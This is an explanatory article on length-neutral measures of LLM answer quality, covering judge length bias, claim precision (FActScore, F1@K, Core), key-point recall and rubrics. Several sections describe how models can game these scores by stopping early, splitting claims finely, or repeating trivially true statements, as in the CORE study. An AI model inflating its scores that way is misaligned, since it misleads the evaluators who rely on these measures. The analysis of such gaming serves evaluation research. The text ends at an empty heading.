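# Length-neutral measures of answer quality: claim precision, key-point recall, rubrics and information density

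## What would make a measure of answer quality length-neutral?

A length-neutral measure of answer quality scores an answer without giving credit for length itself. The demand for one comes from how developers compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants. A cheap and common method is to put two answers to the same question side by side and have a person or an LLM judge pick the better one. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. The result is a holistic preference, which is a single overall verdict with no itemised reasons.

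Both tend to pick the longer answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all the answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. The judges also marked each answer on accuracy, completeness and three other criteria, and doubling the length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale.

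None of this shows whether the longer answers deserved their rankings. A longer reply to a physician may include a dose adjustment that the shorter one left out, or it may give the same advice in twice as many words. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that might have distinguished these cases.

Public votes raise the same doubt. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbot answers. An answer's odds of winning were 8.3% higher for each standard deviation of extra length, after controlling for formatting, vocabulary and the identity of the models. The difference was 44.6% among short answers and 6.3% among long ones. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if extra words mostly filled gaps in incomplete answers, but it doesn't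 prove that they did. Zilinskas and colleagues say that a longer answer may simply be more complete, and that separating presentation from quality takes an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran experiments close to that kind. They explicitly assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, given the question. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it normally grows as the answer gets longer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much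 of the text could not have been predicted from the question alone.

The main tests used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each instruction, then wrote altered answers under various prompts. The same model judged the altered answers against the ordinary ones, which set the baseline at a win rate of 50%.

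In one experiment, Hu and colleagues varied desirability while keeping information mass as steady as they could. Pasting together three copies of the ordinary answer, which triples the length but adds no information, brought the win rate below 50%. Prompting for bias, contradictions, faulty logic, insults or long stretches of unrelated detail brought it well below 50%, while prompting for sound reasoning raised it above 50%. In the other experiment, they varied information mass by prompting for either a concise or a detailed answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise answers won 15.96% of their comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.83%. When human raters compared the same answers, the win rates were 10.81% and 61.61%, so people, if anything, favored the concise answers less than GPT-4 did.

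The pasted answers are the most useful result here. If length alone raised an answer's chances with GPT-4 as judge, an answer three times as long should have won, but it lost. Length seems to affect the judge's decisions mainly through the information that comes with it. This conclusion is tentative, partly because one model wrote the answers, supplied the baseline and did the judging in the main experiments. A request for detail may also change more about an answer than the amount of information in it. And a verbatim copy is about the crudest form of padding (words that add no new content), so a judge that detects it might still reward subtler padding.

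The larger difficulty is that information mass includes any information, whether or not the question called for it. Hu and colleagues describe a case where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 rated an answer that discussed context and nuance for several hundred words above a shorter one that human raters preferred. The long answer probably did contain more information, but hardly anyone would want it in reply to a question that needs one word and perhaps a reason. One remedy is to subtract the apparent effect of length from the verdict, or to compare only answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues go on to do. Another is to drop the single verdict and count what is in the answer.

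### What there is to count

One unit to count is the atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information, which someone extracts from an answer to check on its own. A claim is supported if the chosen source of evidence, such as an encyclopaedia or a set of web pages, confirms it. Another unit is the key point, a piece of information that a good answer to the question should contain, which people who work on search engines call a nugget. Because key points come from the question rather than the answer, an answer can have many supported claims but few key points.

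Two measures follow directly:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

key-point recall = key points the answer contains ÷ key points on the list

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the required content that the answer includes. Neither formula includes a word count, so both seem length-neutral at first.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to mark an answer item by item. The criteria can include key points, but also other qualities and faults. The rubrics for the 30 legal tasks that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released in *JudgmentBench* award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct points for invented or irrelevant material. Information density, the only one of the four measures that explicitly includes length, is the amount of useful content divided by the number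 of words or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) in the answer.

To illustrate these units, suppose someone asks how to descale an electric kettle and gets three answers. A good answer would cover five key points: fill the kettle with diluted white vinegar or citric acid; boil it; let it stand for about half an hour; pour it out and rinse; boil clean water once and discard it before making a drink.

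| Answer | Words | Claims | Supported claims | Key points (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 150 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 375 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Answer A stops after the vinegar has stood. Everything in it is true, but it leaves out rinsing the kettle, so anyone who follows it exactly will get vinegar in their tea. Answer B has all five steps and one mistake. Answer C has the same five steps mixed in with material on water hardness, the chemistry of limescale and the merits of various kettles, and five of its claims are wrong. Most people would probably want B, though someone in a hurry who already knows to rinse the kettle might be happy with A.

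### Three tests of neutrality

"Length-neutral" can mean at least three things. Here, s(x) is the score of an answer x, and L(x) is its length in words.

A measure passes the correlation test if s and L have zero correlation across a collection of answers. This is the easiest test to run, since it needs only existing answers and scores.

The padding test adds words p that contain nothing new to an answer x, and a measure s passes if s(x + p) = s(x). For example, if the text of answer A is repeated once, the answer grows to 120 words but still makes the same four claims and misses the same two steps, so its score should not change.

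The surplus test adds a true statement u that the question did not call for, and again a measure passes if s(x + u) = s(x). For example, u could be "Lemons contain citric acid", added to answer A. This is true and related to the subject, but it does not help anyone clean a kettle.

The correlation test and the padding test can give very different results for the same LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard collection of answer pairs with human verdicts, and correlated each judge's choices with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B (0.0011), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.0025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.0009). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and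 the right verdict was a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so zero means no preference for either length. On this test, the same Llama and Gemini models scored +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24, respectively. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answers at −0.12. These figures do not match a summary line in the paper, which describes all five judges as preferring concision.

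Three judges that showed no length bias on the correlation test still gave many votes to answers because of padding. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may behave differently, but the correlation test can miss length bias in any judge. A correlation across existing answers reflects every difference between long and short ones. If the long answers in a collection ramble or contain errors as often as they add something useful, a preference for length and a penalty for errors can cancel out. The two studies also gave their judges different instructions, and Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one rubric they used, so the contrast between the studies is only suggestive.

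A preference for fuller content can also be mistaken for length bias. Hu and colleagues tested ten reward models, which score answers to steer a language model's training, and found that all ten scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones. They called this length bias, although by their own account the detailed answers contained more information. *RATE* (2024) estimates the effect of a single attribute on the score by rewriting an answer to change that attribute, then rewriting the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites removes the side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, because both versions have them. The estimates differed a good deal from plain comparisons of existing answers, and they suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may come from how people had measured it.

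A more basic objection to the correlation test is that a good measure often should correlate with length. Suppose answer B is longer than answer A because it contains two steps that A lacks. Over a collection of such answers, any score that tracks the missing steps has to rise with length, and forcing the correlation to zero would mean giving no credit for them. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A judge whose verdicts didn't correlate with length on those pairs would be choosing at random. The correlation test makes sense only where long and short answers contain equally much of what the question asked for, and in that case it is more or less the same as the padding test. The near-zero figures on MT-Bench are therefore a little odd, because a competent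 judge should have shown some positive correlation if the longer answers there were even slightly more complete.

A measure may be indifferent to one kind of padding and sensitive to another. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested an LLM-based scorer on 545 short answers by students to questions about handling situations at work or in class. Adding a restatement of the situation made the answers 77% longer and left the scores unchanged. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. (An older essay scorer, which Walsh and Ivan cite, gave duplicated answers an extra 0.93 points on a six-point scale.) A fall in score fails the padding test just as a rise does. Some readers would welcome the fall, since repetition wastes their time, but they want a measure that favours brevity rather than a neutral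 one. Information density favours brevity by design, because padding increases the length it divides by.

The surplus test is harder to pass than the padding test. For example, repeating a sentence doesn't change the number of distinct supported claims, but adding the remark about lemons raises it by one. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) provides a more elaborate example. Its method splits an answer into sentences, represents each sentence's meaning as a vector, weights the vector by its similarity to the question, and calculates how much the sentences together reduce a mathematical measure of uncertainty. The paper requires three properties of such a score: an irrelevant sentence adds nothing, no sentence lowers the total, and a sentence adds less the more has come before it.

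He and colleagues then padded 100 real answers to up to three times their original length. Adding text from answers to unrelated questions changed the score by at most 1.2% on average, across three ways of computing the vectors. Repeating sentences changed it by at most 2.5%. Adding new sentences from other answers to the same question raised the score by 104% to 122% at the greatest length. This is an impressive defence against padding, but the new sentences were chosen for relevance, which is a looser condition than need. Some no doubt supplied something the original answer lacked, while others must have been closer to the lemons, relevant but unneeded. The score does not distinguish between the two, and no sentence can lower it, so an answer like C can only gain from added length. The score would also very likely fail the correlation test on ordinary answers, because longer ones usually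 contain more relevant sentences.

To pass the surplus test, a measure needs a statement of what the question called for, which varies by question. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes between chatbots that can search the web, found that users favoured longer answers, with a length coefficient of 0.334 in the statistical model that turns votes into rankings. For questions that ask for a single fact, the coefficient was 0.156. Answers to those questions averaged 168 words, against 393 for requests for analysis. A sentence of background that is surplus in a factual answer may be needed in an analysis. Someone has to decide which it is, usually by writing a list of key points or a rubric before any answer arrives, and the measure can only be as neutral about surplus as that list or rubric allows.

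## Does claim precision favour short answers?

Claim precision usually favours short answers, even though its formula doesn't include length. Language models tend to make their most reliable claims first, so each further claim is a little more likely to be wrong and the average falls. A model optimised only for claim precision would state one safe fact and stop. But a longer answer can score higher if the extra claims are too obvious to get wrong.

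### How FActScore works

The best-known version of claim precision is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FACTSCORE* (2023). They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Biographies suit the method because they mostly consist of specific statements that an encyclopaedia can confirm.

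The scoring begins with a language model, which splits each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators correct the resulting list. Other annotators then compare each claim with the English Wikipedia and mark it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. The score is the biography's claim precision. For an answer y with a list of claims A(y), and a source of evidence C, that is:

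f(y) = (1 / |A(y)|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C], summed over every claim a in A(y)

Here |A(y)| is the number of claims, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers, excluding any it declines to answer.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Splitting the text into claims matters because a single sentence often contains both supported and unsupported ones. This was true of about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, which contained 4.4 claims on average.

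Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The assumption of equal weight matters most for length. If a person's date of birth counts for as much as the reason they are famous, an answer can leave out the more important claim without losing precision. One example in the paper is a short biography of Mary I of England, which has high precision even though it describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Similarly, answer A in the kettle example has a precision of 1.00 but doesn't tell the reader to rinse out the vinegar.

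Min and colleagues warn that FActScore ignores recall, so a model can score higher by giving fewer facts or by declining to answer more often. They recommend reporting the average number of claims and the share of questions answered next to the score. In an automated test on biographies of 500 people, reported on PyPI's *FActScore* page, Alpaca 65B scored 55.6% and Vicuna 13B scored 46.6%. But Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 51. Multiplying each model's score by its average number of claims gives roughly 9.5 supported claims per biography for Alpaca and 24 for Vicuna. Vicuna declined nearly a quarter of the requests, but even counting those as zero, it gave about 18 supported claims per request, almost twice as many as Alpaca.

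The scores also depend a lot on who or what checks the claims. GPT-4's biographies in the same test scored 73.1% with one of the team's two automatic checkers and 59.9% with the other. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with freely available models for both splitting the text into claims and checking them, and the same biographies scored 50.1%. Across ten models, its scores correlated with the original ones at above 0.99. It seems safe to compare models within one implementation, but not to compare FActScores from different papers.

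The published formula has no defence against very short answers, but the software does. In the code that Min (2023) released, the program multiplies the score of an answer with n claims by

exp(1 − γ/n) if n ≤ γ, and by 1 if n > γ

where γ is a setting with a default value of 10. An answer with eight claims keeps 78% of its score, and one with four claims keeps 22%. Answer A would fall from 1.00 to 0.22, well behind B at 0.90 and C at 0.80.

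In practice the penalty rarely has much effect. According to the PyPI page, ten claims is roughly two sentences, and the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged unless one of them consistently writes overly short answers. The claims in the kettle example average 15 words each, whereas ChatGPT's biographies contained a claim for every four or five words. A real 60-word answer split that finely would have about 13 claims and would not be penalised. Above ten claims, nothing stops a model from raising its score by saying less.

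### Why stopping early pays

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that an answer's successive claims are supported. After n claims, the expected number of supported claims is S(n) = p₁ + … + pₙ, and the expected precision is P(n) = S(n)/n. One more claim changes the precision by

P(n+1) − P(n) = (pₙ₊₁ − P(n)) / (n + 1)

Adding a claim to an answer lowers the answer's expected precision whenever the claim is less likely to be supported than the average of the claims before it, even if it is very probably true. The expected number of supported claims still rises as long as the new claim has any chance of being supported.

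Suppose a model can make ten claims about a person with 95% confidence, another ten with 85% and another ten with 60%, and its confidence is accurate. If it stops after the first ten, its expected precision is 95%, with 9.5 supported claims. After twenty, the precision is 90%, with 18 supported claims, and after thirty it is 80%, with 24. Ranking by precision puts the thirty-claim answer last, although someone researching the person might well want all thirty claims and be willing to check the doubtful ones.

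This argument depends on models stating their most reliable claims first, and the evidence suggests that they do, at least in biographies. Min and colleagues found that claims in the later parts of a biography were significantly less likely to be supported, for all three systems. They suggested that this happens because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear most often in the training data, and because an early mistake may lead to others.

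Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the effect of length by asking GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They scored the answers with their own automatic method, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which splits an answer into claims and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, BAFE runs a single Google search and counts the claim as an error if the results don't support it either.

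| Requested length | Precision, biographies | Precision, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 200 words | 92.2% | – |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The decline is steady but small. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the long biographies repeat what was in the short ones, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were supported. The 500-word biographies would then contain nearly five times as many supported claims as the 100-word ones but still score lower on precision. However, the share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, which matters to a reader who can't tell which claims are unsupported.

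Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes, all on biographies. One was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after that. They also planted an error in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered precision in the opening sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the text was 91.2% with the planted error and 90.8% without it. Error propagation is therefore far too weak and brief to explain the decline.

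Another possible explanation was long context, meaning that a model might become less accurate simply because it has already written more text. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on the person's early or personal life, then a section of about 200 words on the person's career. Only the career section was scored, and its precision stayed between 92.2% and 92.8% however long the first section was.

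The tests supported only one explanation, facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up what it knows well and falls back on what it knows badly. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, with 400 words divided equally between two topics. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same proportions. Dividing the words between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. The total length was the same, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic.

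This is fairly convincing for GPT-4o, but that is only one model, and an old one by now. The experiment also doesn't exclude the possibility that the evidence runs out as answers get longer. The details that a model gives in its fourth hundred words about somebody's childhood are the ones that the web is least likely to document, and some of them could be true even if no page supports them. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators compared 320 claims by language models with Google results. They found support for 55% of the claims and a contradiction for only 2.8%, while the search results didn't settle the rest. BAFE does more checking than that, since it also consults Wikipedia, but a claim it finds unsupported isn't necessarily false. Perhaps the evidence and the model's knowledge both run out, but under either explanation the model that stops early gets the higher score.

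### Choosing how many claims are enough

The obvious repair is to add a measure of recall, but recall needs a list of everything the answer should contain, and nobody can write such a list for an open question like "Tell me about the Hendra virus". Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in their work on SAFE, a claim checker that uses Google Search, and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) recounts, they replaced the list with a number. K is the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about getting more. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and N is the number of all its claims:

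P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is ordinary claim precision. R is a kind of recall that rises with each supported claim until there are K of them and then stays at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low. This is how it ranks the three kettle answers:

| Answer | Supported / all claims | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
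|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 4 | **1.00** | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| B | 9 / 10 | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| C | 20 / 25 | 0.89 | 0.89 | **0.89** |

Each answer ranks first for some value of K, so choosing K means choosing a preferred length, at least when longer answers contain more supported claims. B, which most people would probably want, ranks first only if K is between 5 and 10. If K is 11 or more, C ranks first, even though it includes details about water hardness and makes five mistakes.

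F1@K doesn't remove the effect of length, because it encourages a model to keep adding claims until K of them are supported. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so any claim that is more likely to be supported than not is worth adding. Some bad guesses are too, since an answer with a score of 0.60 gains on average from a claim that has only a 35% chance of being supported. Once the answer has K supported claims, R stays at 1 and the score depends on precision alone, so the incentive to stop returns.

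The score therefore depends on how K is chosen. Song and colleagues use F1@K in VeriScore, their version of claim checking. For each kind of question, they set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. This gave 32 for the LongFact questions, 26 for biographies, 21 for requests for simple explanations and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. An answer with exactly the median number of claims gets an F1@K equal to its precision. One with half as many can't score above 0.67, even if every claim in it is true.

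Setting K to the median avoids picking a number by hand, but K then depends on how much models write rather than how much readers need. If every developer made its models wordier, K would rise and an unchanged answer would score lower. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and that brief, direct answers score worse if other models pad theirs with auxiliary information. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 on VeriScore. The November 2023 version wrote about 8.6 and averaged 43.5, a drop that Song and colleagues attribute to its shorter answers.

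Later papers have kept the formula but changed how they set or describe K. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims rather than all claims, which lowers the target whenever the models make mistakes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants, but leaves the experimenter to choose it. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* has the most defensible value, because its task fixes in advance what the answer should contain. The text must include every claim on a given list, so K is the length of the list, and recall counts the listed claims that appear in the text.

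### How to inflate precision

Stopping early helps precision only if later claims are riskier than earlier ones, and they need not be. Adding the true remark that lemons contain citric acid leaves answer A at 1.00, but raises B from 0.90 to 0.91 and C from 0.80 to 0.81. Precision therefore fails the surplus test for any answer that contains an error. It passes the padding test if someone repeats the whole answer, because the supported claims and the total both double, but it fails if they repeat only the true parts.

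(A narrow source of evidence gives some protection. FActScore's automatic version looks for support on the subject's own Wikipedia page, so a true digression about something else usually counts as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a defect, with some reason. It marked down a correct statement about who directed a film because the statement was on the film's page and not on the actor's.)

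In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce obvious or repetitive statements, and these models could reach a FActScore above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is a human being has a precision of 100%. In such cases precision favours long answers, if anything, because each trivially true sentence makes any errors a smaller share of the claims.

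Their remedy, Core, is a filter applied after the answer is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It starts with a set of statements, H, that would be true of almost anyone in the category, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". It then weights each claim c in the answer by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements. The weight is −log P(c | H), so a claim that follows from H gets a weight near zero. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Ten versions of "Biden is a human" reduce to one at most, and subtracting a small amount from every weight removes that one too. Only the remaining claims go to the fact-checker.

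In tests, Jiang and colleagues found that adding empty or repetitive content to a biography with errors could lift its ordinary precision above that of a clean one, but not after Core had filtered the claims. Core therefore handles trivial and repeated claims well, but is weaker against surplus ones. It would probably keep the claim that lemons contain citric acid, because that doesn't follow from anything obvious about kettles. An optional setting multiplies each claim's weight by a judgement of its relevance, but the lemon claim is arguably relevant even though the answer doesn't need it.

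Splitting an answer into finer claims can also raise its precision without any change to the answer. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If Longwood House were an ordinary Napoleonic museum, the original statement would be false and should score 0%, but two of the four claims would be true, so it would score 50%.

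Core treats this case like repetition. The fullest of the four claims implies the other three, so Core can keep only one, and its weights favour the most informative. If a claim divides into two parts that don't imply each other, Core keeps the whole whenever it is less probable than the product of the parts' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a coin lands both heads and tails. Checking the halves separately would give 50%, while checking the whole gives 0%.

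VeriScore addresses splitting by extracting fewer, fuller claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with the details that identify it, such as time and place. The extractor skips advice, opinion and fiction. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Skipping unverifiable material also makes the score less sensitive to some kinds of padding, such as a cheerful closing sentence, which contains no claim to count.

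But fuller claims are harder to check. The claims that Song and colleagues took from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, and those from GPT-4's simple explanations averaged 12. One of their examples says that winning a 1968 karate championship *solidified* Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the championship and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. VeriScore often marks claims like that as unsupported, because it groups undecided claims with contradicted ones. An answer that explains why something happened may therefore score lower than an answer of the same length that lists dates and places. Splitting answers more finely gives credit for fragments, and it isn't obvious that any level of detail avoids both problems.

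Checking each claim on its own causes a different weakness. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share their names with others on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure, both named Dick Hanley. Every claim in the biography has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so its FActScore is 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

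Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups claims before checking them. Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. The method then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three men scored 71%, down from 100% under the uncorrected measure. If a text makes clear that it describes two different people, its claims form two groups and its score does not drop. When human annotators applied both measures, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower for the models that tended to merge people.

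F1@K would not help here and could make things worse. A model that has too few facts about one John Hemming can reach K by adding claims about the degrees or careers of others with that name, since those claims also pass the check. Core has no obvious way to catch this either, because the added claims are informative and don't repeat one another.

### More accurate claims, but nearly as many answers with errors

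Measuring errors per claim and per answer can give very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

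An invented example reproduces the arithmetic. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The probability of at least one error in an answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate per claim by 23%, to 3.85%. With 20 claims, the share of answers containing an error would fall to about 54%. With 25 claims, it would be about 62.5%, only 3% lower than at the start, so the five extra claims would cancel most of the improvement.

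The card's 23% could instead mean that the share of correct claims rose by that proportion. This is possible only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which could be true of conversations selected because of errors. OpenAI says that these conversations don't represent ordinary use, so neither figure is much evidence of how often a typical answer is wrong.

The share of answers with any error penalises long answers more than claim precision does. Adding a claim with a 99% chance of being right to an answer whose claims average 95% raises its expected precision, but there is still a small chance that the new claim will be the answer's only error. By this measure, only answer A to the kettle question is good, and B, with one mistake, is no better than C, with five. Someone who will follow every instruction in an answer has reason to care whether it contains any error, while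 someone looking up one fact has more reason to care about the share of claims that are right.

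## Does key-point recall favour long answers?

Key-point recall favours long answers, although it doesn't reward padding. A sentence raises the score if it adds a listed point and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so a model that isn't given the list does best by including every point that might be on it.

Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, define recall in a way that makes this easy to prove. Let F be the list of facts that a complete answer should contain, and let G be the facts in the answer. For each listed fact f, C(f, G) is the set of facts in the answer that cover f, singly or in combination. Recall is the share of listed facts for which this set isn't empty:

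R(G) = (1 / |F|) × Σ 1[C(f, G) is not empty], summed over every f in F

If we add further facts, H, to the answer, whatever covered f before is still there, so R(G ∪ H) can't be less than R(G). This is true even if H is repetitive, irrelevant or false.

In the kettle example, answer A has a recall of 0.6, and B and C both have 1.0. Recall can't separate B from C, although C is 225 words longer and has four more mistakes. C could add the history of the electric kettle, or claim that limescale is a kind of mould, and still score 1.0.

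Recall therefore passes the padding test. Unlike claim precision, it also passes the surplus test, as long as the surplus statement isn't on the list. The bias towards length comes from the model's uncertainty about the list. Suppose a model assigns probability q to one more sentence supplying a missing point from a list of n. Adding the sentence raises expected recall by q/n, so even a sentence with a 1% chance of supplying a missing point is worth adding.

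### How long the list is

If nothing penalises extra text, the list of key points is the main limit on how much a model gains by writing more. People compile these lists in several ways. In the pyramid method, an early approach to judging summaries, several people summarise the same text, and each point gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that include it. Assessors can also compile a list by reading many systems' answers, and a language model can extract one from a reference answer or from documents retrieved by a search engine.

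Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the last route in *LONG2RAG*, and their figures show how much the length of a list can vary. To test how well models use long documents, they paired each question with five web documents averaging 2,444 words. They define a key point as a concise piece of information from the documents that a complete and accurate answer needs. GPT-4 Turbo read the documents several times, looking each time for points it had missed, and then merged the duplicates. This produced 28,611 points for 560 questions, or about 51 per question.

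Most of these points were only related to the question. Qi and colleagues estimated that about 30% met their definition. An automatic filter removed the weakest, and human annotators checked the rest. The final set has 280 questions and 2,055 key points, or about seven per question. On the unfiltered list, a model would have needed to make about 50 points for full marks, most of them unnecessary. The number of listed points works rather like K in F1@K, since it sets how much a model has to write before writing more stops raising its score. Its advantage is that it depends on the question rather than on how much other models write, but this holds only if whoever makes the list leaves out what the answer doesn't need.

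### Matching an answer to the list

A person or program also has to decide which points an answer contains. Ardestani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about which European directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference answer names Federico Fellini, Jean-Luc Godard, Ingmar Bergman and Ryszard Bolesławski, with a reason for each. The answer to be marked refers to Fellini only as "Il Maestro" and gives Bolesławski's name in its English form. It mentions Godard only as an inspiration to a later director, and the Bergman it names is Bergman Jr., a different man.

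This answer covers two of the four directors, Fellini and Bolesławski. A program that only matched names might also score it two out of four, by crediting Godard and Bergman instead. Here the misses and the wrong credits cancel out, but name matching probably favours long answers, because they mention more names in passing.

LongRecall, the pipeline that Ardestani and colleagues built, works in three stages:

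1. It splits the answer into facts of about the same size as those in the reference, and replaces pronouns with names so that each fact makes sense alone.
2. For each reference fact, it shortlists the facts in the answer with the most similar wording, allowing for small differences in spelling.
3. A language model checks whether any fact on the shortlist, or a combination of them, entails the reference fact. For example, "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" doesn't entail that he directed *Inception*.

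If the check succeeds, the pipeline marks the reference fact as covered. Otherwise it makes a second shortlist, this time by similarity of meaning, and checks again. Any reference fact that fails both checks counts as uncovered.

The proof that recall never falls as facts are added assumes perfect matching, which no pipeline achieves. Each additional fact gives the checker another chance to report a false match, which favours longer answers. But an additional fact can also push the right one off a shortlist, which lowers measured recall. In *Long2RAG*, GPT-4o did the matching and was right in 87% of the 180 cases that two annotators reviewed. Its errors could include both kinds, and it isn't clear which is more common in long answers.

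The scoring of partial matches may also affect whether recall favours long answers. LongRecall and *Long2RAG* mark each point as present or absent. One key point in *Long2RAG* says that independent musicians need to understand five licensing terms: music licensing, music lawyer, synchronization license, master use license and rights owners. An answer that explained only the synchronization and master use licenses got no credit, although these are arguably the two most useful terms.

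Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, give half credit in such cases. Their method, WIMPE (Weighted Importance Multi-Point Evaluation), has GPT-4o divide a reference answer into scoring points and give each one a weight w of 3 if it is critical, 2 if moderate and 1 if minor. GPT-4o then gives the answer a mark m for each point: 1 if the answer covers the point fully, 0.5 if partially and 0 if not at all. The score is a weighted form of recall:

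S = Σ mᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over every scoring point i

Half credit reduces the incentive to elaborate, because an answer that mentions every point briefly scores higher than it would under all-or-nothing scoring. Weights don't discourage surplus material, since B and C in the kettle example would both score 1.0 whatever weights the five steps had.

### A length allowance

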